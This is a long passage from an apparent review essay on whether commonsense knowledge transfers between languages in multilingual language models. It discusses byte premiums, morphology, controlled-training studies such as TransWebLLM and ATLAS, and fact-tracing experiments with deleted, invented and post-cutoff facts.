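Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French inherited much of their vocabulary and grammar from Latin. Their speakers also write about many of the same foods, customs and events. Whatever makes XLM-R do well in Spanish will probably make it do well in Portuguese too, so the Portuguese score adds little new evidence.

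A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information is lost. If *n* languages in a group have an average correlation *r* with one another, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With six languages and an assumed correlation of 0.7, this comes to 6 / 4.5, or 1.3. The comparison would then be closer to one language doing better than the rest than to six.

Comparing languages within a family avoids part of the problem but leaves few languages to compare. The correlation between corpus size and X-CSQA accuracy is 0.09 among the six Germanic and Romance languages and 0.39 among the other seven, which don't form a family. With so few languages, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

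### Corpus size in bytes

The corpus sizes are also flawed because they are measured in bytes. Some scripts, such as Hindi's, need more bytes per character, so the same content takes up more space in some languages than in others.

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, call the ratio between two languages the byte premium. For language *A* relative to English, it is

byte premium = bytes of a text in *A* / bytes of the same text in English

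A language's byte premium, estimated from parallel texts, is the number of bytes it needs to express the same content as one byte of English. Burmese has the highest premium in the paper's main table, at 5.10. Georgian has 4.34, so 1 GB of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 MB of English. The premium depends on the number of characters a text needs as well as the bytes per character, and some languages, such as Chinese, need fewer characters.

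Dividing the size of each part of XLM-R's corpus by its byte premium gives its size in English terms:

| Language | Byte premium | Corpus (GB) | English equivalent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.05 | 66.6 | 63 |
| Swahili | 1.07 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Vietnamese | 1.35 | 137.3 | 102 |
| Urdu | 1.71 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Russian | 1.82 | 278.0 | 153 |
| Hindi | 2.37 | 20.2 | 8.5 |

The adjustment raises the ratio of English to Hindi text from 15 to 35, close to the 32 that a count of tokens gives.

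The adjustment doesn't explain the Russian scores. Russian still has more than twice as much text as German, yet it scores lower on all three tests by Lin and colleagues. The correlations here exclude Chinese because it is missing from the table of premiums. The correlation with X-CSQA accuracy is 0.55 both before and after the adjustment. On the Mickey Probe, it rises from 0.18 to 0.32, which is still weak.

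Arnett and colleagues predicted the scores of ten models from the XGLM, BLOOM and mT0 families in 22 languages on five tests, including XCOPA, XStoryCloze and XWinograd. They adjusted each language's share of the training data for its byte premium, which reflects how many bytes the language needs to express the same content as another. This makes the comparison between languages fairer in principle. The adjusted shares predicted scores better than the published shares did, but the improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

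### Complex word forms

Some languages put much more information into a word than English does. The Turkish *arabaları*, "the cars" as the object of a verb, joins *araba* (car), *-lar* (plural) and *-ı* (object). Agglutinative languages build words from separate pieces like this, while in fusional languages such as Spanish, a single ending often carries several meanings. Agglutinative languages have many rare word forms, which could make them harder for a model to learn.

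*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) combined the scores of several multilingual models on tests that included XCOPA, XStoryCloze and XWinograd. It confirmed that models do better in fusional languages, even after controlling for each language's share of the training data, its family, the model and the test.

They then tested three explanations. The first was that tokenisers split agglutinative words in the wrong places, but the splits matched the boundary between stem and ending more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%). The second, inefficient use of tokens, seemed to explain only a small part of the difference.

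The third was that agglutinative languages had less training text than the byte counts suggested. To test this, they used the models from *Goldfish* (2024), each trained on a single language with the amount of text scaled by its byte premium. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Arnett and Bergen concluded that no language is harder for a model to learn because of its word forms, and that differences in the amount of data explain the gap.

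The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.077, but the *t* value beside it (1.18) corresponds to about 0.24. Either way, a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference.

In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) point out that, besides the byte adjustment, the *Goldfish* models had different tokenisers, a larger vocabulary, different training text and a different set of languages. Any of these changes could have shrunk the gap. A cleaner experiment would train two models in the same language with the same tokeniser, one on 10 MB of text and the other on 10 MB multiplied by the byte premium.

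They also object to comparing perplexity between languages, because it depends on the wording of the test text. "Do you know how to play chess?" and "Can you play chess?" are both good translations of the same Spanish question, but one may be much easier for a model to predict.

The byte premiums are another reason for doubt. They are only 1.04 for Turkish, 1.06 for Finnish and 1.02 for Hungarian, all agglutinative languages written in Latin script. Scaling by the premium gives a Turkish model 4% more text, which is unlikely to remove much of a disadvantage. The adjustment is large mainly for languages written in other scripts, such as Georgian and Tamil.

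Sorting languages into two types may also hide the effect. Poelman and colleagues instead count how many different tokens can follow a given token inside a word. The average in their parallel corpus is 2.1 for English and 7.1 for Finnish. Lithuanian, which is classed as fusional, averages 6.26, while agglutinative Estonian averages 6.27. Poelman and colleagues haven't yet tested whether having more possible continuations lowers a model's accuracy.

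The first result, that models do better on the benchmarks in fusional languages, is still the most relevant to common sense. Arnett and Bergen's later result is about how well small models predict text, and they did not repeat the benchmark analysis with adjusted amounts of data.

### Studies of many factors at once

Larger studies compare several properties across dozens or hundreds of languages. In *Exploring the Maze of Multilingual Modeling* (2023), Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal tested mBERT, the smaller XLM-R and a version of GPT-3 on two tasks. The tasks were sorting sentences in 204 languages by topic, such as sports or health, and predicting the next token in BBC news articles in 43 languages. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the model's top five guesses.

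They analysed the scores with decision trees. A tree looks for the property and cut-off that best divide the languages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, then divides each group again. The candidates were the amount of training text, a general rating of how well resourced the language is, family, script and word order. The first division was as follows:

| Model | Sorting by topic | Predicting news text |
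|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Amount of training text | Family |
| XLM-R | Amount of training text | Script |
| GPT-3 | General resource level | Script |

The amount of text ranked first in only two of the six cases. But the results for news text may partly reflect how finely the tokenisers split each script, since finer splitting makes the next token easier to predict.

Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal extended the topic test in *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (2024), adding BLOOM, BLOOMZ and XGLM in several sizes. They built three decision trees for each of 31 model set-ups, 93 in all. One covered all the languages, one those in the model's training data, and one those outside it.

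When all the languages were analyzed together, the first split was on the amount of training data in 29 of the 31 decision trees. The cut-off was usually close to zero, so this split mostly separated languages that were in the training data from those that were not. Among languages in the training data, the first split was on the amount of data in 22 trees. Among languages not in the training data, it was on script in 23 trees and on language family in 8. This suggests that a model can apply what it learned from one language to another with a similar script.

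These rankings of factors are less stable than the counts suggest. When two properties occur together, a tree uses whichever divides the scores slightly better, and the other may not appear. For the smallest BLOOM model, the tree split languages in the training data first by general resource level when the model got no examples, but by amount of text when it got two examples per topic.

The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence. In the resource-level tree for that model, 29 poorly resourced languages averaged 0.174 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 15 better-resourced ones averaged 0.379. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal report *p* < 0.001 for this difference. But the tree-fitting procedure chose this split because it separated those same scores well, and the test treats related languages as independent.

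Neither task tests common sense. A model can often classify a sentence as being about sports from a single familiar word, such as the name of a football club, which may be why script matters so much in languages the model wasn't trained on. Recognising one word helps much less with commonsense questions, such as why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase.

### Separating languages from tests and models

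Average scores can mislead when languages appear in different tests. Suppose language A appears only in an easy test and scores 70%. Language B scores 80% on the same test and 50% on a harder one, for an average of 65%. Language A has the higher average, although B did better on the only test they share.

Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, correct for this by treating each score as a sum:

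score = overall level + language effect + test effect + model effect + noise

They fitted this to 1,364 published scores from 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. Haitian Creole appears only in XCOPA, where models score relatively well. It ranked among the top ten languages by simple average, but 34th after the correction.

The correction assumes that a language has the same advantage or disadvantage on every test. For Haitian Creole, this means using one commonsense test to estimate how models would do on the other ten datasets. The method also ranks the languages without explaining their positions. However, Hu and colleagues found similar rankings when they repeated the analysis on other benchmarks. The rank correlation with one of them was 0.87 across the 50 languages the two analyses shared.

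In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) also analyse properties of the languages. They tested seven open-weight models with up to 122 billion parameters and analysed reasoning separately from knowledge. The reasoning tests were XCOPA, XStoryCloze, XWinograd, a reading test and two maths tests. After adjusting for the test and the model, languages typically differed from the average by 8.8 points.

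Adding resource level, family, script and three measures of distance from English reduced the unexplained difference to 2.1 points. Uppadhyay and colleagues estimate that these properties account for 92% of the variance between languages (interval 73% to 99%), but they can't say how much each contributes. The estimates for the distances from English were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, because the distances overlap with family and script.

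The 92% probably overstates how well researchers could predict the score in a new language. A category such as Greek script contains only one major language, so it can capture anything unusual about Greek. When the researchers used another method to predict scores in languages it hadn't seen, the predictions were off by about 7 points on the reasoning tests. Part of that error is noise in individual scores, but the error is large compared with a typical difference of 8.8 points.

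The best single predictor of scores on the reasoning tests was the similarity between a model's internal representations of English and the other language. This was measured by giving each model the same sentences in both languages and comparing its middle-layer activations. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with scores 9.4 points higher. Similarity may not be the main cause of the higher scores, since more training text could increase both.

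Which languages were hard varied more between models on XCOPA than on any other test. Kendall's *W* was 0.31, compared with 0.58 on XStoryCloze and 0.78 on XWinograd. Bad translations make questions harder for every model, so the weak agreement between models on XCOPA suggests that translation is not the main reason for the gaps between languages. However, agreement would also be weak if those gaps were small, because chance would then decide much of the order.

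Recent studies of other kinds of questions also find that script and the amount of text matter. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) estimates an advantage of 12 to 13 points on factual questions when the source and target languages share a script. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tests spatial reasoning and finds similar patterns of scores in Arabic and Thai. These languages share neither a family nor a script, so the result fits a shortage of training text in both scripts better than a similarity between the languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) finds that the amount of digital material on a language is the best predictor of how accurately models answer questions about its grammar, and that the language's distance from English is the third-best.

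### Undisclosed training data

All these studies require figures for how much text in each language a model was trained on. The makers of leading models seldom publish these, so researchers use substitutes. The most common substitute, a rating from 0 to 5 of how many digital resources a language has, is the same for every model. For GPT-3.5, Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal used the word counts that OpenAI had published for the older GPT-3.

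The general rating of a language's resources is a poor substitute for its share of a model's training data. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal found that the rating's correlation with the data shares available to them was 0.52 for mBERT, 0.48 for XLM-R, 0.37 for BLOOM, 0.31 for XGLM and 0.18 for GPT-3. The two can differ when developers deliberately include more text in low-resource languages, as BLOOM's did.

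A poor substitute makes training data look less important than it is. If its errors are unrelated to everything else, the correlation it shows with accuracy is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation of the substitute with the real amount

If a model's performance in a language correlates at 0.8 with the amount of training text, but researchers use a proxy that correlates at 0.5 with that amount, they would see a correlation of only 0.4. A regression could then attribute some of the difference in performance to language family or script, since both correlate with the amount of text.

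After allowing for every property they measured, Uppadhyay and colleagues still found that some models scored about 5 points higher or lower than expected in particular languages. They attribute this to undisclosed choices about training text, such as how much of each language to include and how strictly to filter it. Older models such as XLM-R and BLOOM, whose developers disclosed these choices, therefore remain useful for studying the effect of training data.

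## Models trained with controlled amounts of each language

Researchers who train their own models know how much text in each language the training data contains, and they can change one amount while keeping the rest of the setup fixed. This removes most of the confounds in the correlational studies. Suppose two models share an architecture, a tokeniser and a test, but one was trained on five times as much Chinese text. A poor translation of the test or an unfamiliar script could lower both models' Chinese scores, but it couldn't easily explain a difference between them.

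However, these models are small and unrealistic. Han and colleagues used 64 high-end processors for about 50 hours to train a single model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is far smaller than current chat models. Models with a few million parameters take much less computation to train, but they are so bad at commonsense questions that researchers measure how well they predict text instead. Most of these experiments also mix two to ten languages, whereas XLM-R was trained on a hundred.

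### English and Chinese in different proportions

The most direct evidence on common sense comes from eight models that Han and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens each. Three used equal amounts of English and Chinese web text, three used 90% English and 10% Chinese, and two used 90% English and 10% Arabic. In five of the models, English passages with machine translations replaced 10 or 40 billion tokens of the ordinary text.

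These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the two English–Chinese models without such parallel text:

| Test | Chinese score, 250B Chinese tokens | Chinese score, 50B Chinese tokens | English score, 250B English tokens | English score, 450B English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 46.0 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 60.1 |
| StoryCloze | 68.3 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| WinoGrande | 53.1 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 57.2 |
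| Facts about named entities | 50.8 | 46.9 | 67.8 | 70.0 |

The model trained on a fifth of the Chinese text did about as well on the Chinese commonsense questions as the model trained on all of it. Its score on facts was 4 points lower, more than sampling error would explain. The WinoGrande scores are too close to the 50% chance level to provide much evidence.

The total was fixed, so the model with less Chinese also had 200 billion more tokens of English. That English may have made up for the missing Chinese, which would be transfer. Or a model this small may have been unable to use more than 50 billion tokens of Chinese. The second explanation seems less likely because going from 250 to 450 billion English tokens still raised HellaSwag by 4.6 points, so the model had not reached its limit in English. It may have reached its limit much earlier in Chinese if the extra Chinese web pages were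 repetitive. A model with 50 billion Chinese and 250 billion English tokens would help to settle this, because it would have less Chinese without more English, but none of the eight models had that mix.

English also leads Chinese by 9.5 points on HellaSwag when both languages have 250 billion tokens. Han and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of English in the world's data, but the amount of text was the same, so the English text would have to be better or more varied. Poor translation of the test may also contribute to the gap. On 100 exam questions machine-translated by the same method, human raters gave the Chinese versions 3.85 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, against 4.31 for an existing human translation. Chinese was the only language compared in which the machine translation was clearly worse.

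Parallel text helped with facts much more than with common sense. In the nine-to-one Chinese models, 40 billion tokens of it raised the score on facts from 46.9% to 56.4%, but HellaSwag rose only from 45.7% to 47.7% and StoryCloze from 70.4% to 71.8%. In Arabic, the gains were 3.6, 1.9 and 0.5 points. Han and colleagues conclude that some of the model's English abilities transferred to Chinese. That may be right, but the Chinese half of the parallel text is translated English web content, so the model could have learned some of that content directly in Chinese. That half is also machine-translated, like the test, and Artetxe and colleagues found that training on translated text raises scores on translated questions.

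*Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) reports that continued training on translation pairs improved the commonsense scores of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. This result has the same ambiguity, and another because nobody outside Meta knows exactly what the Llama models had already been trained on.

### The same content in ten languages

Another approach is to train a model on the same documents in every language. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) took about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages and machine-translated them sentence by sentence into Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. They then trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, from scratch on the English text and its nine translations.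 They shuffled the documents, so a page and its translations seldom appeared close together.

The same content takes up very different numbers of tokens in different languages. With the study's tokeniser, the English documents take up 115 billion tokens, the Swahili ones 184 billion and the Arabic ones 311 billion. Giving each language the same number of tokens would have given Arabic little more than a third as much content as English.

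These are the scores on XStoryCloze, in per cent, beside those of two models of similar or somewhat larger size trained on ordinary text:

| Language | TransWebLLM (1.3B) | Gemma (2.6B) | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.9 | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| Russian | 58.8 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
| Spanish | 58.3 | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| Indonesian | 57.6 | 60.9 | 60.0 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Swahili | 57.0 | 54.9 | 49.5 |

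TransWebLLM's scores in languages other than English differ by less than 2 points, compared with 11 for Gemma and nearly 15 for Qwen2.5. On XCOPA it scores 63.4% in Italian and 62.0% in Swahili, while Qwen2.5 scores 62.0% and 53.4%. Spanish is related to English and shares its alphabet, Swahili shares only the alphabet, and Arabic is neither related nor written in the same alphabet, yet these differences hardly affect the scores when the training content is equal. This is the best evidence that models usually do badly in Swahili because they were trained on so little of it.

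Part of the evenness across languages could be a floor effect, since guessing gets 50% on XStoryCloze and scores of 57% to 59% leave little room for languages to differ. But a floor effect can't explain why TransWebLLM scores higher than both of the other models in Swahili and 9 to 11 points lower than them in English.

The training text had the same content in every language, so differences in content don't easily explain English's lead of 7 to 9 points. However, the English text was written by people, while the text in the other languages came from a small translation system. The English test is also the original. On physical commonsense questions, the model scores 71.1% in English but only 56.5% in Welsh, where guessing would score 50%. The Welsh translations in the training text or the test may be worse than those in the other languages.

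The quality of the translation system doesn't seem to matter much in well-resourced languages. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier model trained on English, French, German and Spanish versions of a corpus, translated by Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model. It scored 41.4% on HellaSwag in English, 38.0% in French, 35.7% in German and 38.7% in Spanish. TransWebLLM's scores are within about a point of these. Both models score lowest in German, as do Gemma and EuroLLM, which were trained on other text, so the German version of the test is probably harder than the French and Spanish ones.

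Text translated from English has an obvious gap in its coverage of everyday life elsewhere. On COPAL-ID, a test of cause and effect that Indonesian speakers wrote about their own surroundings, TransWebLLM averaged 48.8%, no better than guessing between the two options. It scored 60.6% on the Indonesian version of XCOPA, which was translated from English. Further training on 90 billion tokens, about half of them ordinary web text in the ten languages, raised its COPAL-ID score by 8.8 points to 57.6% and its XCOPA score by 5.2 points.

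The web text may have taught the model about Indonesian life, but it may also have taught it more natural Indonesian. The same extra training raised its average on tests of French grammar and vocabulary, which don't depend on knowing French speakers' customs, from 65.1% to 74.8%. Since the model's XCOPA score improved too, local knowledge probably accounts for only part of the gain on COPAL-ID.

These results don't show transfer, because each everyday fact in the training text appeared in all ten languages. To test whether training on one language improved performance in another, Wang and colleagues would have needed to train a model on the Swahili documents alone and compare its Swahili scores with those of the model trained on all ten languages.

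### Experiments that measure the prediction of text

Some much larger sets of experiments do make that comparison, but they measure how well a model predicts unseen text. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models in 252 languages, each with at most about 45 million parameters. Each model was trained on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of a target language. For most models, the researchers added text in ten other languages, either the most or the least similar to the target. Their measure of similarity combined sentence structure, geographical distance and shared vocabulary. They used the same tokeniser for a given target language throughout, so that scores within that language were comparable.

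The results are expressed as the amount of target-language text that would have had the same effect. In the best case, adding 100 million tokens of similar languages helped a language with 1 million tokens as much as 33% more of its own text would have, so it took about 300 tokens of similar languages to replace one token of the target language. With dissimilar languages, the gain was equivalent to 22% more text. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion tokens in other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the target-language text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest.

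The harm was probably due to the models' size. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and found that larger models lose less when languages are added. They fitted the prediction error *L* with this formula, where *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens per language:

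*L* = *L*∞ + *A* · *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* · *K*^ψ / *D*^β

The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The estimate for φ is 0.11, so a model needs more parameters as languages are added. The estimate for ψ is −0.04, so it needs slightly less text in each language, which is a sign of transfer. By this formula, a model that covers four times as many languages at the same quality must be 1.4 times as large but needs 32% less text per language.

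*ATLAS* also measures which languages help which. The researchers train one model on the target language alone for *d* = 42 billion tokens, then train another on equal parts of the target and a second language, and count the tokens *t* that it needs to predict the target language equally well:

transfer score = (2*d* − *t*) / *d*

If the second language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. The researchers measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other results. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 target languages in the main table. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. These published scores are normalised, so the difference between the two averages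 is easier to interpret than their signs. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A.

A model can get better at predicting the next token without gaining commonsense knowledge. Prediction depends mostly on spelling, grammar and common phrases, and training on a related language can help with all of these without teaching the model any everyday facts.

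In *Match the Script, Adapt if Multilingual*, Fujinuma, Boyd-Graber and Kann (2022) trained models of the same design as the smaller XLM-R on about 200 MB of Wikipedia per language, tuned them on English examples of a task, and tested them in languages missing from the training text. On labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, adding Russian to the training languages raised accuracy in Bulgarian by 31.2 points, and adding Hindi raised accuracy in Marathi by 9.3 points. The paper has no commonsense test, but on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is closer to commonsense reasoning, adding Russian raised accuracy in Bulgarian by only 3.7 points.

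The studies disagree about what makes training on one language help with another. Chang and colleagues found that similar sentence structure mattered most, while Fujinuma and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues found that a shared script did. Controlling how much of each language a model is trained on doesn't settle the question, because each added language still brings all its properties at once. Russian and Bulgarian share both a family and a script, as do Hindi and Marathi, so we can't tell from either pair whether family or script matters.

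### Text in the wrong language

All these experiments depend on knowing what language the training text is in. Developers sort web pages by language with software that makes mistakes. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that supposedly English corpora contained text in many other languages. Even a share below 1% comes to hundreds of millions of tokens in a large corpus. Models trained on these corpora performed better in the other languages that appeared more often in the training text. Some of their apparent transfer from English was therefore ordinary learning from text in those languages.

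Leakage matters more when the model is meant to have less of the target language. In the best case that Chang and colleagues report, 100 million added tokens helped as much as about 330,000 tokens of the target language. Leakage could explain that whole gain if just 0.33% of the added text was in the target language. Software is also more likely to confuse similar languages, which would make them look more helpful. However, adding 1 billion tokens should have let in ten times as much target-language text, and it brought no further benefit, although the models may have been too small to use the extra text.

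Chinese text mixed into the English data is much less of a problem for the comparison between 250 and 50 billion Chinese tokens. If 0.1% of the English text in the nine-to-one model was Chinese, it added 0.45 billion tokens to the 50 billion, too little to matter.

Leaked text that is bilingual may help a model more than its length suggests. A page with a sentence in both English and Spanish shows the model which words correspond, and could help it use knowledge from one language in the other. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests this by removing bilingual documents from the training text. Translation quality, measured by overlap with reference translations, fell by 56%. Accuracy on cross-lingual question answering fell by less than 10%, and scores on understanding and reasoning tests, including HellaSwag, XStoryCloze and XWinograd,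 hardly changed.

Bilingual pages therefore don't seem to be what gives models their common sense in a second language. This result is equally consistent with common sense transferring without those pages and with models learning it separately in each language. If a model learns its Spanish common sense from Spanish text, there is no transfer for the missing pages to disrupt. The XStoryCloze and XWinograd comparisons covered only English with Spanish and French, languages with plenty of text to learn from.

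### The missing experiment

No experiment described here combines equal content, controlled amounts of text, related and unrelated languages, and a commonsense test. One could do so with two sets of documents, A and B, that describe different everyday situations and exist in both English and the target language. For each target language, researchers would train four models:

| Text in the target language | Text in English | Invented accuracy in the target language |
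|---|---|---|
| A | none | 60% |
| A | A | 62% |
| A | B | 66% |
| A and B | none | 70% |

In these invented scores, training on B in the target language raises the score by 10 points. Training on B in English raises it by 6, but English text that adds no new content also raises it by 2. The remaining 4 points are the best estimate of everyday knowledge carried over from English. This estimate may be slightly too low, because training on A in both languages could itself teach the model how the languages correspond.

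If scarce data explains the gaps, B should help when it is in the target language but do little when it is in English, giving scores such as 60%, 60%, 60% and 70%. Languages with equal content should also score similarly, whatever their language family. Strong transfer would give scores more like 60%, 60%, 70% and 70%, because B would help about equally in either language. A third possibility is 60%, 66%, 66% and 70%. English would then help equally with or without new content, so the model would be gaining some general skill from English but no everyday facts.

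The choice of languages matters as much as the choice of text. Comparing Afrikaans with Indonesian would again help to separate the effects of kinship and script, and Tamil would add a language that shares neither with English. Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so researchers could convert the same corpus from one to the other, changing the script but not the language. If English text helped more in Afrikaans than in Indonesian, that would point to kinship, and if it helped more in Latin-script Serbian than in Cyrillic Serbian, that would point to script.

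Translated documents have the same content as the originals if the translations are good. With text that native speakers wrote, researchers would have to adjust the amounts by the byte premium, for example by using 2.37 GB of Hindi for each gigabyte of English. Ideally, some of the documents and test questions would be written originally in English and some in the target language. Questions about local customs would need a separate score, given how badly TransWebLLM did on COPAL-ID.

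The test would also need about 1,100 questions per language for a 4-point difference between two models to exceed the margin of error at accuracies around 65%. *Global PIQA* has only 103 shared questions. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each model should be trained at least three times with different random starting values.

Training four models in each of three languages and two versions of Serbian, three times each, would take 60 runs, or about 192,000 processor-hours at the scale of Han and colleagues. Using a tenth of the text would cut the processor time to a tenth, but the models might then do little better than guessing, and all four scores would look alike. Everyday facts are also so common in text that A will contain many of the facts in B unless the researchers keep A small or choose the situations very carefully. Planting invented facts in the training text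 avoids that overlap, but it tests something other than common sense.

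## Tracing knowledge learned in one language into another

To show cross-lingual transfer in the strict sense, researchers must ensure that a model answering in one language could have learned the fact only in another. They have done this by deleting facts from Persian training text, inventing facts that appear in no training text, and using events that took place after a model's training ended. Bad translations and unfamiliar scripts matter less here than in a comparison of scores, because they can hide transfer but are very unlikely to produce false evidence of it.

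### Deleting facts from Persian text

The experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and code. The researchers then trained it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with 8 billion tokens of the earlier material to preserve its English ability.

They then chose 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, and trained further models on altered versions of the Persian text:

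- One version had no sentence that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which removed 0.6% of the tokens.
- Another had no sentence that mentioned the subject at all, which removed 8.5%.
- As a control, a third version was missing a random 7.8% of the text but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer.

The test gives the model five versions of a Persian sentence, one with the correct answer and four with false answers, and counts the version the model rates most probable as its choice. Random guessing would score 20%. A model might associate a Persian name with Iran without having learned anything about the person, so the false answers for an Iranian's birthplace are other large Iranian cities. A native speaker wrote the Persian sentences, which avoids translation errors.

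| Persian training text | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Persian | Persian accuracy on facts answered correctly in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| All of it | 52.6% | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Random sentences missing | 54.2% | 47.2% | 61.6% |
| No sentence with both subject and answer | 52.8% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| No sentence with the subject | 51.6% | 32.4% | 39.9% |

Deleting random text didn't lower the scores, so the lower scores in the last two rows must come from the missing facts. Deleting only the sentences that contained both subject and answer wasn't enough, and the researchers suspect this is because the model could still connect the two when they appeared in neighbouring sentences.

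The 39.9% in the last row overstates the share of facts that transferred, because the model with no Persian training scored 27.5% on the same measure. Correcting for guessing, with 27.5% as the chance level, gives (0.399 − 0.275) / (1 − 0.275) = 0.17, so roughly a sixth of what the model knew in English was usable in Persian. Across all 500 facts, the corresponding scores are 32.4% and 26.0%, a difference only slightly larger than the margin of error.

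Facts about famous subjects transferred better. Persian accuracy was near the floor for subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and 46–51% for those mentioned 100,000 to 10 million times. Facts about Iranian figures and other Persian-related subjects scored only 25.0%, but that figure is based on just 24 facts because the model knew so few of them in English.

The design may understate transfer because deleting every sentence about Einstein also deletes the Persian spelling of his name, so the model has to recognise an unfamiliar string before it can use what it learned in English. The researchers tried putting the names back in neutral sentences that revealed none of the facts, but accuracy across all the facts fell to 28.0%. They suggest that the repetitive sentences may have given the model a shallow, Persian-only representation of each name. This problem should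 affect everyday knowledge less, since a model trained on Persian will know the word for "glass" from many other contexts.

### Teaching models about invented people

Inventing the facts removes the need to search a corpus for them. Lasik and colleagues gave 400 fictional Poles a year of birth, a year of death and a home city, and then proceeded as follows:

1. Tune a model on questions and answers about all 400 people in English, and about half of them in the target language as well.
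2. Stop when it answers 90% of a separate set of validation questions correctly.
3. Ask it in the target language about the people it has met only in English.

Training on half of the people in both languages gives the model practice with the questions in the target language. These are the accuracies on the other half, in per cent:

| Model | French | Italian | Polish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
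| Llama 1B | 36.1 | 34.1 | 37.1 | 24.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3B | 36.0 | 38.5 | 27.5 | 18.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 8B | 46.8 | 46.1 | 27.9 | 26.6 | 14.9 |
| Qwen 8B | 26.6 | 27.9 | 22.9 | 16.2 | 7.8 |

The model has to produce the answer itself. Picking one of the 20 cities at random would be right 5% of the time and picking a year almost never, so guessing should score about 2% overall. Even the Japanese scores are well above that, which is clear evidence that some knowledge transfers, although every model in the table lost more than half of it.

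The test is easy in that the model can sometimes connect two strings it has already seen together in English, since Polish names often stay unchanged in other languages and years keep the same digits. The commonsense statement "ice melts in the sun" shares no such strings with its Hindi translation.

Gao and colleagues' earlier test with invented places gave much lower scores. Llama 8B scored 7.0% on it in French, compared with 46.8% on the invented people. Lasik and colleagues note that the earlier test also requires models to learn translations of the place names, which some failed to do in Chinese and Japanese. But Llama 8B translated 89% of the names correctly into French, so translation can't be the main reason for its low score. The amount of transfer evidently depends a lot on which facts researchers invent and how they teach them.

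Transfer also depends on how well the model connects the two languages. Lasik and colleagues gave some models extra training on translated sentences and on instructions in several languages, to make the models' internal representations of translations more alike. This raised Llama 3B's score from 27.5% to 47.7% in Polish and from 18.3% to 31.4% in Chinese, although the extra text contained nothing about the invented people. The extra training didn't help Llama 1B.

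### Using events after the training cut-off

Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCLKTBench*, used real facts that were too new for the models to have learned. They collected films, songs and sports matches from at least six months after each model's training data ended. They also asked the model for a short summary of each item and discarded the item if the summary contained correct details. This removes items the model already knew about, such as a film that was in the news before its release.

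They then trained the model on documents about the remaining items in one of five languages (English, French, Spanish, Japanese or Mandarin) and asked four-option questions in the others. Of the facts that a model got right in the training language, it also got between 57% (OLMo-2-7B) and 75% (Qwen2.5-7B) right in another language. Transfer into Japanese and Mandarin was weaker than into the European languages, and it was often weaker from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English.

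Guessing distorts these scores, which look much better than those for the invented people. OLMo answered only about 39% of the questions correctly in the training language, where guessing alone would get 25%. Corrected for guessing, this means it had learned about 19% of the answers, so roughly half of its correct answers were lucky. When it guesses correctly in one language, it has only a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly in the next.

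If guesses in different languages are independent, OLMo must have answered correctly in the second language for about 91% of the facts it had learned rather than guessed. The same calculation gives about 90% for Gemma-2-9B, although its published transfer score is much higher than OLMo's (74% against 57%). The differences between models' transfer scores may therefore mostly reflect how much each model learned initially.

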